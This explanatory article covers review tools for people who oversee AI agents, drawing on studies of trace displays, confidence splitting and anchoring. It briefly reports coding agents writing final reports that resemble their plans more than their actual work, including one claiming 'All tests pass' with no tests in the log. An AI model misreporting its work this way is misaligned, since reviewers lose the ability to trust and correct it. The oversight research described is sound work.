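# Review tools for people who oversee AI agents: case summaries, grouped exceptions and referral to specialists

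## What does a person who reviews an AI agent's work do, and why is it hard?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a browser or a database, with little direction between steps. Organisations use agents for insurance paperwork, customer requests, software changes and web research. A person, the reviewer, remains answerable for the agent's work and accepts the result, changes it, rejects it or refers it to a specialist, someone with expertise or authority that the reviewer lacks. Agents produce far more than reviewers can read, so reviewers use software that summarises a case, groups similar cases or passes hard ones to a specialist.

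### What the agent does and what the reviewer sees

A basic chatbot produces one output for each question, while an agent works in a loop. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the loop as planning, acting, observing the result, adjusting and repeating. Zhao, Foo and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks*, write it down formally. At step $k$ the agent has a context $C_k$ (the request plus whatever it has gathered so far), a goal $g$ and a tool $t$. It takes an action $a_k$, which can be a piece of reasoning, a call to the tool or a check on earlier steps, and this yields an output:

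$$y_{k+1} = a_k(C_k, g, t)$$

A separate operation $a'_k$ then writes the output into the context, and the loop repeats until a stopping condition holds:

$$C_{k+1} = a'_k(C_k, y_{k+1}, g, t)$$

Much of the reviewer's trouble comes from the second line. Suppose an agent handling a refund request reads the wrong purchase date from the database. That date stays in the context for every later step, so the agent can apply the refund policy perfectly and still reach the wrong result. The final answer will look well reasoned. To find the mistake, the reviewer has to go back to the step where the agent read the date.

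The trace is the record of the agent's steps that the reviewer sees. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) lists what current systems include in it: an overview of the planned steps, descriptions of the actions and the reasons for them, summaries of groups of actions, references to sources, and screenshots if the agent used a browser.

Some of this material deserves more trust than the rest. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, separate three records that a coding agent leaves behind: the plan it states, the log of the tool calls it makes, and the report it writes at the end. The agent composes the plan and the report. The surrounding software records the log, so a reviewer can check the other two against it. They compared these records across 5,851 real developer sessions. Sessions with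 a log averaged about 65 tool calls, and the final report referred to roughly one action in eleven. Leaving things out is what a report is for, and nobody wants to read that the agent opened a file. But the share stayed the same whether or not the session later needed human correction, so a reader could not take a fuller report as a sign of sounder work. (All of this concerns coding agents; nobody should carry the exact figures over to refunds.)

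Reviewers could avoid the problem by reading the whole trace, but they often don't. Several of the software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skip an agent's displayed reasoning, or stop reading partway, because it is too long or takes too much time or attention.

### When people review

A person can set the goal, approve a plan, confirm a transaction, watch the run, interrupt it, inspect the result or investigate after something has gone wrong (*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, 2026). In practice, an organisation with a steady stream of cases can review actions before they are taken, review only exceptions, or review a sample afterwards, and most will want some mixture of these.

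When review comes before an action, the agent stops and waits for permission. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives two commercial examples. OpenAI's browser agent Operator asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk operations. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for a yes or no, or hand control back so that a person can change the details before anything runs.

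The arrangement works only if the agent asks early enough and at the right level of detail. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* points out that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the arguments of a single step, and that an agent that asks after an irreversible action is only notifying the user. Asking about everything fails too, since people stop reading prompts they see all day. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) therefore matches the check to the stakes, with a preview or explicit approval for payments, deletions and similar actions, and a log with later verification for low-risk navigation.

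Under exception review, the agent settles most cases without a person. An exception is a case that the agent or a rule sends to a person, for example because the sum is above a limit, two records disagree, or a confidence score is low. Software development is moving this way. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, has placed the company at a stage of AI adoption that *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) interprets as one where people manage only by exception.

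In sampling, the reviewer gets a random selection of finished cases, whether or not anything looked odd. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, found sampling used alongside exception review. In two of the deployments they studied, one of which prepares insurance approvals for clinicians, a language model scores its confidence in each of the agent's responses. Experts review the low-confidence responses and a random share of the high-confidence ones.

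In 2025, Pan and colleagues also surveyed people who build agents and found that 68% of the deployed systems ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Agents probably run for more steps now. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of millions of interactions, reports that Claude Code now works on its own for longer.

### Two errors and two biases

A reviewer can make two kinds of mistake: accepting a wrong result (over-reliance) or rejecting a correct one (under-reliance). Someone who rejects everything misses no errors but is useless as a reviewer, so you can't tell how good a reviewer is just by counting the errors they miss.

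Two well-known sources of over-reliance are automation bias and anchoring. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other information shows it to be wrong. For example, a reviewer might accept an agent's recommendation to refuse a refund on the grounds that the customer "received the goods", even though she has the courier's record open and it shows that the parcel never arrived. Anchoring, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes it, makes people more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before they have formed their own. This can happen even when the reviewer has no contrary evidence. If she reads "refuse" first, she may find the customer's vague email less convincing than she otherwise would have.

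Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents make both problems worse than earlier AI systems did. A reviewer has to judge an agent's reasoning, its choice of tools, the inputs it gave them, its changes of plan and its output, rather than a single number such as a risk score. All of this arrives faster than anyone can go through it. Long use of agents may also wear down the attention and skill that reviewers need.

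### An invented refund desk

An example with an invented firm and invented numbers illustrates the shortage of time. The firm's agent receives 1,000 refund requests a day, settles 880 and sends the other 120 to four reviewers as exceptions, each with a recommendation.

The four reviewers each have 6.5 working hours, or 26 hours in total, which leaves 13 minutes for each of the 120 exceptions. Reading a case in full takes 20 minutes, so they could finish only 78 cases and would leave 42 unread. Instead, they skim, or they read some cases properly and approve others without checking them properly.

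Now suppose the agent's recommendation is wrong in 10% of exceptions, the reviewers catch 60% of those errors, and 1% of the settled cases are wrong.

| Route (invented numbers) | Requests a day | Agent wrong | Reviewers catch | Errors that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions | 120 | 12 | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Settled by the agent | 880 | 8.8 | 0 | 8.8 |
| Total | 1,000 | 20.8 | 7.2 | 13.6 |

Reviewers miss about 5 of the 12 errors among the exceptions each day. About 9 more errors are in cases the agent settles itself, which never reach a reviewer. The agent is ten times as reliable on those cases as on the exceptions, but they contribute more of the uncaught errors because there are so many of them. Perfect reviewers would only reduce the daily total of uncaught errors from about 14 to about 9.

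Reviewing only exceptions misses confident mistakes of a kind that nobody foresaw, because a case becomes an exception only when the agent registers some doubt or the case breaks a rule written in advance. A firm could have excellent figures on its exceptions for a year and still not know whether the error rate among settled cases is 1% or 5%.

A random sample of settled cases is the remedy, though it measures errors more than it catches them. If the invented firm reads 20 settled cases a day in full, it will find about one error every five days. After 20 working days it will have read 400 cases and found perhaps four errors, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 2.5%, or 2 to 22 errors a day. This estimate is crude, but it is precise enough to reveal a rate of 5%. The sample has to be random because reviewers who pick the cases that look suspicious are reviewing exceptions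 again.

Twenty full readings take 6 hours and 40 minutes, slightly more than one reviewer has in a day. That leaves reviewers with under 10 minutes for each exception instead of 13.

The table leaves out under-reliance. If the reviewers overturned one in twenty of the 108 correct recommendations (again an invented rate), they would add about five mistakes, roughly as many as they let through.

### What happened to reviewing at one company

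Real organisations seldom publish figures like these. The closest to a measured case comes from software, where a developer submits each proposed change as a "pull request" and a colleague traditionally reviews it before it goes into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer, and they reached that target after ten months. By then the company attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI, according to its own labels.

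The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of human reviewers grew to 1.5 times its level, so there were about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and AI reviewers examined about 84%, up from about 19%.

The remaining human review also became less thorough. The share of pull requests that received a review with at least one written comment fell from about 39% to about 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at about half. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed capacity for careful review and to have handled the extra demand by approving more pull requests without comment.

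That last interpretation goes a little beyond the data, because a reviewer can read a change fully and carefully, find nothing wrong and approve it without comment. Developers also did not have to undo a larger share of changes than before, and bug fixes did not cluster after AI-written changes. He and his colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that such measures miss many defects, service failures and gradual harm to the code's maintainability. The data also come from a single company with unlimited AI budgets, which is not typical.

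He and colleagues measured the time from first edit to completion that the slowest tenth of pull requests exceeded. Across the company, this threshold rose to about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For pull requests that received a human review with comments, it rose from about 63 hours to a peak of 114 and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall figure improved because more pull requests skipped this kind of review, so a manager who watched only the overall figure would have wrongly concluded that the bottleneck had cleared.

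Bodkin and colleagues see a similar pattern in leading open-source AI projects, which are producing more code and getting fewer human review comments per line. Code from automated accounts gets far fewer still. Comments per line is a weak measure if AI systems write wordier code, but the decline is consistent with the pattern.

### What the tools should do about the time

In the invented refund desk example, the reviewers are 14 hours short each day. Each of the three kinds of review tool is meant to reduce a different part of that shortfall.

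A case summary is a short account of one case that an AI system writes for the reviewer. It puts the request, the relevant records and the agent's reasons on one page, which should cut the reading time from 20 minutes to under 13. Many software developers already use AI in this way. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% used it to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved their attention. The time saved is worthwhile only if the summary includes everything that would have changed the reviewer's decision.

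Exception grouping puts together exceptions that share a feature or cause, so that one investigation can cover many of them. Suppose 30 of the 120 exceptions came from the same fault in a courier's tracking data. A reviewer could then look into the fault once instead of 30 times. The time saved depends on the 30 cases really having the same cause.

Escalation means passing a case to someone with more expertise or authority. It should stop a reviewer from spending 40 minutes on a suspected fraud that a specialist would settle in ten, leaving the reviewer more time for cases they can judge. It does not reduce the total amount of reading, and if reviewers escalate too many cases, the specialists will run short of time instead. None of the three tools applies to the 880 requests that the agent settled by itself, so the firm still needs time to review its random sample of those.

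## What must a reviewer see to find an agent's mistakes?

A review tool saves time by leaving out parts of an agent's work, so its designers have to know which parts a reviewer needs to notice a wrong result. The most direct evidence comes from three small studies that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a team largely from Microsoft Research, published in February 2026. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system whose agent browses the web, runs code and handles files. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who already knew something about agents. The team watched people work with Magentic-UI's ordinary trace, then tried three shorter displays, and finally tested an interface that combined the parts that seemed to help.

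### Small errors in a long trace

Magentic-UI's users can read the trace, edit the plan, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions, so the participants had more control than someone who receives a finished case. They ran three tasks at once so that the study would show how people review while busy with other things.

One task was to work out how much a family of two adults and two children, aged 5 and 2, would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets for four visits. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer, even though the researchers marked generously. In six attempts the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got the right answer.

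The agent also made assumptions without comment, meaning choices that the question did not settle and that affect the result. Ticket prices varied from day to day, and the three participants who noticed wanted different solutions: use the average, use the highest price, or count only weekends. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which matters because residents have their own prices. Two participants noticed this assumption, one because the agent asked and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

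In one of the other two tasks, a participant ordered a pizza with two side dishes, read in the trace that the agent had put three items in the cart, and believed it. The cart in the browser held only two. In the other task, a search for tuna appetisers on a recipe site, five of ten attempts failed, mostly because the agent never scrolled down to a section whose heading was already on the screen. Every step in such a trace can look correct because the agent's mistake was to leave a step out.

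Many participants looked mainly at the final answer and opened the trace only if something seemed off. One noticed that the agent was not using the official website and said this rather defeated the point, but trusted it anyway. Since participants could steer the agent and try again, the failure rates reflect both the agent's limits and the participants' oversights. The aquarium estimate is the clearest evidence about reviewing, because half of the participants missed information that was visible to them.

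### Three shorter displays

For the next study, the researchers condensed finished runs by hand into three kinds of display. Participants had to imagine that they had set the task earlier and were returning to check the answer. They could mark it "correct", "incorrect" or "insufficient information". The full trace was available beside each display.

The flowchart showed the agent's main actions as boxes joined by arrows. The text with citations was a short passage justifying the answer, with underlined phrases that opened the relevant screenshots. The third display listed requirements and assumptions. Requirements are conditions that a correct answer must meet, and someone can write them down before the agent starts (a search for a Friday train ticket has to cover Friday). Assumptions are harder to predict, so they have to be drawn from the run itself. In a question about museum passes, for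 example, the agent assumed the family would bring no guests.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7 min 7 s |
| Text with citations | 52% | 83% | 4 min 54 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 9 min 2 s |

The list did best, but I would not lean hard on the ranking.

The percentages represent 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements. Each display also had different tasks, so the flowchart's tasks may have been harder. "Insufficient information" counted as a correct response to both of the wrong answers shown with citations, but to only one of the two wrong answers shown with each of the other displays. Eight of the 12 participants had also taken part in the earlier study.

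Users also took longest with the list when the answer was wrong, and they went back to the full trace more often (eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations). Some complained that the list took the answer out of context. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wonder whether this discomfort made people think harder. If so, part of the list's benefit came from the extra reading it prompted, and a designer who removed the discomfort might lose that benefit.

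Participants did value seeing the agent's assumptions and what it had been unable to find, which only the list showed. One liked the assumptions because they suggested alternatives, whereas citations led the reader through the agent's own reasoning. Another ranked the list first because it showed what the agent couldn't find, while the other displays conveyed unfounded confidence.

### More confidence, the same number of missed errors

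In the final study, the trace included the list. Each requirement had a green check mark if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if this was unknown, or a red cross if something contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the user to the highlighted passage or screenshot behind it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this combined interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half the answers were wrong. Participants could use a browser freely and had about five minutes per task.

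Accuracy was 73% with the ordinary trace and 77% with the combined interface. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report averages for each kind of judgement, and the counts follow from them:

| Judgement | Ordinary trace | Combined interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Wrong answer accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right answer accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Right answer rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
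| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |

People caught the same number of errors with either interface. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from two correct answers that users of the ordinary trace rejected.

The confidence figures are more worrying. People who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than people who accepted a right one when they used the ordinary trace, but about equally sure when they used the combined interface. A firm that rechecked its reviewers' least confident approvals would have found some of the missed errors with the ordinary trace, but would have done little better than chance with the combined interface.

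The researchers express the rise in confidence among people who missed an error as Hedges' $g$, the difference between two averages divided by their typical spread $s$, with a correction $J$ for small samples:

$$g = J\,\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{combined}} - \bar{x}_{\text{ordinary}}}{s} \approx 0.96 \times \frac{1.18}{1.34} \approx 0.85$$

By convention, an effect size above 0.8 is large. But the 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so it barely excludes zero. The calculation also treats judgements as independent, although one person could contribute two. The time saving is even less certain. People who found an error took 230 seconds on average instead of 271, and the interval for the difference includes zero.

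The set-up may also have hidden a real benefit. Many participants used the browser to do the task themselves, which would have reduced the difference between the two interfaces, and several doubted they would go to that trouble in everyday life. Real reviewers also see wrong answers far less than half the time, and people who rarely see errors probably look less hard for them.

*HANSEL* (Zhang, Hwang and Nam, 2026), a later study with a different tool, found a similar pattern. It first examined 96 runs of web agents and found that only about a quarter of the steps contained anything a person would need to verify the answer. The rest were failed attempts, page loading and scrolling. The tool uses a language model to pick out the pages that matter and reopens them live, with the agent's filters and search terms still in place. If the agent looked for flats in Highland Park when the user wanted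 Detroit, the user can see the wrong location and correct it there.

Fourteen people tried the tool on eight tasks and compared it with an interface that offered the answer, source links and the full trace. When they got the answer right, they took 130 seconds with the tool and 168 without it. Their confidence rose from 4.8 to 6.1 out of 7. They submitted the right answer in 82% of cases with the tool and 75% without it, a difference that Zhang and colleagues could not distinguish from chance. Where the agent had been wrong, the figures were 68% and 61% (19 and 17 out of 28). This is a stricter test than the one in the Magentic-UI study, since people had to correct the error as well as spot it. The tool may well improve accuracy a little, but its effect on confidence was much clearer.

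Finding requested information in a trace is also different from noticing a mistake. *AgentGUI* (2026), which presents an interface for long-running agents, tests whether people can find information by asking eight participants 14 or 15 factual questions about each run, such as what the agent produced and how it spent its time. This is a sensible test of whether people can find what they are looking for, but the participants who missed the estimated aquarium price did not know that there was an estimate to look for.

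### Why a reasonable process misleads

In the study of the three displays, participants who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". Trusting an answer because the process seemed sensible was the most common form of over-reliance the researchers saw, and people caught the fewest errors with the flowchart, the display that put the process first.

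It is a natural way to judge a colleague, since people who don't know what they are doing tend to have odd plans. It works badly for an agent that produces a sensible plan almost every time. Let $R$ stand for "the process looks reasonable". By Bayes' rule, seeing $R$ changes the odds that the result is right as follows:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid R)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid R)} = \frac{P(R\mid\text{right})}{P(R\mid\text{wrong})} \times \frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}$$

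Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of an agent's results are right, and that the process looks reasonable in 95% of the right cases and 90% of the wrong ones. Seeing a reasonable process then moves the odds that a result is right from 9 to 1 to 9.5 to 1, so the reviewer should go from 90% sure of the result to about 90.5% sure. The mistake is usually in how the agent carried out a single step, which an overview of the process leaves out.

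A study of coding agents provides some support for this. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how far agents departed from their stated plans. On average, the agents skipped 28% of the planned steps, but the size of the departure did not predict whether a developer later changed or removed the agent's code, a rough measure of the quality of the work (the odds ratio was 1.00, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.35).

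They also found that when the agent followed its plan, the sequence of actions in the final report matched the log. When the agent departed from the plan, the report resembled the plan more closely than the actual work. A reviewer who reads only the report may therefore think the process was tidier than it was.

Green check marks have a related weakness. In the Magentic-UI study, the researchers filled in the marks from the agent's own trace, so a requirement that the agent wrongly recorded as met received a green check. The mark looked like the result of an inspection but added no new evidence. One participant said the system seemed "100% confident" because a check mark leaves no room for doubt. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the rows of green marks helped raise confidence, but they did not test the marks separately from the rest of the interface.

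People also tended to check what was easy to check. They redid the arithmetic or compared a screenshot with the text beside it, found no discrepancy, and missed an error elsewhere. Some participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues likewise confirmed that the agent had taken the expected actions without examining whether those actions were right. Each successful check gives reviewers a small reason for confidence, so a tool that makes the easy checks easier gives them more reasons to be confident. A tool can withhold the AI's verdict and show only the evidence, but a selection of evidence can reassure people in the same way.

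### What reviewers ask for

Designers can also ask reviewers what they need to see. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes workshops with four groups of three people from psychology and computer science, all of whom had experience of marking student work. The participants oversaw an AI system that had marked 82 test answers. They had 20 minutes, or less than 15 seconds per answer, so they faced the same volume problem as people who oversee agents, although this system was not an agent with tools.

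All four groups started by marking the answers again themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's. They soon found this hopeless and frustrating. One participant knew that the job was to oversee the system, but the answers looked like an exam, so they started marking out of habit.

The groups then designed their own interfaces on paper. They asked for a clear statement of their role, information about where the AI was strong or weak, work that made a difference, and contact with other reviewers. Every group wanted to sort or group the answers, for instance to find students who had narrowly failed. Two groups removed the option to accept or reject individual answers, because it encourages people to mark everything again. Removing it suits refund requests that an agent has already settled better than exceptions, which someone has to decide case by case.

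The kind of error people looked for also affected how they felt about the work. One participant who looked for undeserved points felt bad because every correction lowered a student's marks. Another in the same group looked for students whom the AI had failed unfairly and found this more satisfying. Reviewers at a refund desk might also feel bad about their work if they are only ever asked to find overpayments.

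Faas and colleagues did not test the paper designs. Several participants wanted to see the steps behind the AI's decision, but Magentic-UI's users caught the fewest errors with the flowchart, which showed them roughly those steps. The requests are a better guide to what will keep reviewers willing to do the job than to what will make them accurate.

### Six questions about one refund

The errors reported in these studies suggest six questions that a tool should let a reviewer answer. None of the studies tested the six together, so the list is an unproven proposal.

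In one exception from the invented refund desk, a customer ordered a coffee machine for £240 on 28 April and received it on 6 May. On 3 June she writes that it leaks and that she would like her money back, or a new machine if the firm has one. The firm allows returns for 30 days but does not specify when the 30 days begin. The agent recommends refusal and describes a process that looks entirely reasonable. It reports that it found the order, checked the return window, found no evidence of damage and concluded that the request came too late.

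| Question | What the reviewer needs to see (all details invented) |
|---|---|
| What did the customer ask for? | Her own message. She reports a fault and would accept a replacement, but the agent treated the case as an ordinary return. |
| What did the agent assume? | It counted the 30 days from the order, which makes her 6 days late. Counted from delivery, she has 2 days to spare. |
| What did it look for and not find? | Photographs of the leak. It searched the attachments to the refund form and nowhere else. |
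| What did it never check? | The warranty and the stock of replacements. The log contains no query about either. |
| What contradicts the result? | A support chat from 20 May in which she reported the same leak, within 30 days on either count. |
| What can the firm still undo? | Nobody has sent the refusal. The agent has cancelled her prepaid return label, but staff can issue another. |

The reviewer has to see the request in the customer's own words because a list of requirements is an interpretation. If the agent has turned "it leaks" into "wants to return item", it can meet every requirement and still answer the wrong question. Several Magentic-UI users also revised their goals once they saw partial results, so the tool should show both the first and latest versions of the request.

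A review tool should show only some of the agent's assumptions, since an agent makes dozens of small choices and most don't matter. A workable rule is to show an assumption if a different choice would change the result, and to show that other result next to it. The starting date of the 30 days easily meets this test. The agent may also have no good reason for its choice. For the Seattle Children's Museum, which lists all its prices on one page, Magentic-UI's agent consistently assumed that the family lived in Washington State, but for the aquarium, where residents have to tick a box, it consistently assumed that they didn't. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also found that a very short list of assumptions made some people suspect that the tool had left something out, which seems reasonable.

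"Not found" is useful only if the reviewer can also see where the agent looked. In one of the Magentic-UI tasks, the agent had to find a film with Isabelle Adjani that met certain conditions. It answered that no such film existed, but *Nosferatu the Vampyre* met them all. A reviewer who reads "no evidence of damage" in the refund case needs to know that the agent searched only one form, because the customer may have sent her photographs by email. The reviewer should also see what the agent did next. If a youth price is missing, for example, replacing it with an estimate can make the whole calculation wrong.

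A trace records what the agent did, so it is harder to display what the agent never checked. Agents seldom report this themselves. Only about 5% of the claims in the coding agents' reports, as counted by a language model, concerned something the agent had not done. In an example from Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, an agent reported "All tests pass" although the log contained only file reading and text searches. They suggest that an interface could mark any claimed outcome that no action in the log verifies. A refund tool could similarly compare the queries in the log with a fixed list of checks for faulty goods and mark any that are missing. Zhang and colleagues describe an even simpler signal, an empty space where the evidence should be. When one agent named a wheelchair-accessible bar from "domain knowledge" without consulting a page, their tool would have had no evidence pages to show,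 and this would have alerted the user.

The evidence that contradicts an agent's conclusion is often in records the agent didn't use in its reasoning. The support chat of 20 May is one such record, and a tool that shows only the evidence behind the recommendation will omit it, even if the tool works accurately. A person or another program has to search the customer's records for reasons to pay the refund. The display should then distinguish contradicted requirements from unknown ones, as the combined Magentic-UI interface did, because the reviewer needs to look for more evidence about an unknown requirement, whereas a contradiction means that at least one record or conclusion is wrong.

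A program can fill in some of these answers more reliably than others. It can detect missing queries and cancelled labels from the log. Picking out assumptions and relevant evidence takes judgement, and the Magentic-UI researchers did it by hand, presumably more carefully than a working system would. The automatic selection by Zhang and colleagues found 86% of the pages that human annotators considered relevant. It missed about one in seven, which is reason enough that a reviewer should be able to reach the full trace.

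The answer to the last question determines how urgent the others are. Irreversible actions are rare enough to list in full. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that irreversible commands, such as deleting whole folders, made up 0.3% of the coding agents' actions. In the refund case, the reviewer has time to read the support chat because the refusal has not gone out. If the agent had already sent it, the firm could still pay later, but the customer might have thrown the machine away. Besides accepting or rejecting, several Magentic-UI users wanted to go back to the faulty step, change it and let the agent continue from there. In the refund case, the reviewer would correct the start of the 30 days and have the agent work out the refund again.

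## Should a review tool show the AI's verdict or only the evidence?

In the coffee machine case, the reviewer reads "refuse" first because the tool puts the agent's recommendation at the top. The firm could instead show her only the customer's message, the dates, the returns policy and the support chat. She would then have to work out the answer herself, which would take longer but might make her more accurate.

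The most detailed test of this idea is a Google DeepMind study, *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). Participants checked facts in sentences written by a chatbot, with varying amounts of help from a second AI system that had checked the same sentences. The verdict was the second system's label, "accurate" or "inaccurate".

### Dividing the work by confidence

The team took 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence, and the team treated the majority label as correct.

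They then trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to do the checking. It splits a sentence into claims and searches the web for evidence for or against each one. It then picks out quotations, explains what they show, and labels first the claims and then the whole sentence. A simple program rejects any output with a quotation that does not match the search results word for word.

To measure the AI's confidence, the researchers ran it 50 times on every sentence. On average about 33 of the 50 runs passed the format check. If $n_A$ of these runs ended in "accurate" and $n_I$ in "inaccurate", the more common label became the AI's verdict, with confidence

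$$c = \frac{\max(n_A, n_I)}{n_A + n_I}$$

If the AI answered "accurate" in 20 of 33 runs, the verdict was "accurate" with a confidence of 0.61. The score can't fall below 0.5. It measures how consistently the AI reaches an answer, not whether the answer is right, so an AI that made the same mistake in every run would score a perfect 1. In this study, though, verdicts with higher confidence were more accurate.

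The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual human raters, non-specialists whom the team recruited online, were right on 75.1%, and a majority vote among several raters was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, the human majority was right on 71.3% and the AI on only 60.5%. Using the human answer for those 280 sentences and the AI's answer for the rest gave 89.3% accuracy.

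That is a gain of about 30 sentences. The researchers picked 0.62 because it gave one of the best results on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be slightly smaller on new ones. The AI made about 125 mistakes among the 1,638 sentences it kept. As at the invented refund desk, most of the remaining errors were in cases that no person saw.

### What to show people on the hard cases

Jain and colleagues then tested ten groups of about 72 people each, varying what each group saw when checking the low-confidence sentences. One group had no help from the AI, and the others saw different parts of its output, with a warning that it could be misleading. Everyone could search the web.

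Three of the ten groups show the pattern:

| What people saw | All 280 sentences | AI's label right | AI's label wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus explanations and labels | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The last figure is an estimate that follows from the other numbers in its row.)

People who saw the labels and explanations did very well when the AI was right and badly when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Quotations helped less when the AI was right but did no harm when it was wrong. They were the only one of the nine kinds of help to produce a significant overall improvement.

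Anchoring is the obvious explanation, since someone who reads a quotation without a label still has to decide what it implies. If the AI misread a source, the person can still read it correctly. In the refund case, a reviewer who sees both dates and the wording of the policy can question how the agent counted the 30 days.

The results only partly fit this explanation, because the label alone did not clearly do harm. People who saw only the label did somewhat worse than people without help on cases the AI got wrong, but the difference fell just short of significance. Adding a confidence score to the label made the drop significant, and adding quotations and an explanation made it large. Explanations without a label did no significant harm either. It seems that people give up their own judgement only when they get both a conclusion and a reason to believe it, which is unfortunate because most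 review tools offer both.

Laziness doesn't seem to be the full explanation either. The researchers offered some participants a bonus worth an hour's pay if they got at least 80% right. Among people without help, the bonus raised accuracy on the sentences that the AI had mislabelled from about 61% to 67%. People who saw the AI's labels and explanations did much worse on the same sentences, with or without the bonus.

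### When would showing the verdict pay?

The table suggests that a verdict could be useful if the AI were right often enough. Let $p$ be the share of cases in which the AI is right, $a$ the reviewer's accuracy in those cases and $b$ the reviewer's accuracy in the others. Then

$$\text{overall accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)\,b$$

With quotations alone, a person's accuracy is 0.793 when the AI is right ($a$) and 0.64 when it is wrong ($b$). With labels and explanations, $a$ is 0.86 and $b$ is about 0.45. The two displays give the same overall accuracy when the AI's own accuracy, $p$, is about 0.74; above that, labels and explanations give higher accuracy. But once $p$ passes about 0.76, the AI alone is more accurate than a person with either display. It therefore makes sense both to ask a person and to show them the label only when $p$ is between about 0.74 and 0.76.

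This is a rough calculation, because $a$ and $b$ would surely change on easier sentences. But Jain and colleagues found much the same thing directly. On sentences where the AI was more confident, people did better with some of the displays with labels than with quotations, but the AI alone did better still, so using people didn't help.

The formula also treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, and a firm may not. At the invented refund desk, the agent is right in 108 of the 120 exceptions each day. Suppose the refund reviewers had the same $a$ and $b$ as the fact-checkers. Showing them the recommendation would save about seven correct recommendations a day from being overturned, and about two more wrong ones would get through. The total number of mistakes would fall, but reviewers would miss more of the errors that the firm pays them to catch. (At those rates the firm should really send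 everyone home. Reviewers would overturn at least 15 correct recommendations a day in order to catch 8 wrong ones at best. A reviewer is worth having only if she rarely overturns a good result.)

### Practice changes the answer

The study's best-known number is 91.3%, the accuracy of the combination when people checked the 280 hard sentences with the help of quotations. It comes from a follow-up where 264 people used that display, giving enough ratings for a majority vote. The majority was right on 84.5% of the hard sentences.

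Practice probably accounts for a good part of the two-point difference from the 89.3%. That figure came from the first round, while the follow-up was open to people who had taken part before, and the raters had been getting better. In a third round, individuals without any help were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. With these practised raters, the combination reached 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotations, so the quotations no longer made a noticeable difference. The third round had fewer ratings per sentence, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable.

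The fairest evidence for quotations is therefore the earlier rise from 67.3% to 73.3%, between separate groups that worked at the same time. That result still deserves some caution because the team compared each of nine displays with no help at all. If none of the displays had any effect, at least one comparison would still give a $p$-value of 0.023 or lower roughly one time in five.

The evidence that verdicts cause harm is stronger. The harm was large in the second round, and in the third, the full display of quotations, explanations, labels and confidence lowered practised raters' scores on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. This matters for a refund desk, where reviewers do the same work every day. Experienced reviewers may gain little from well-chosen quotations, and they can still do worse if they see the verdict.

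### Harder and more varied tasks

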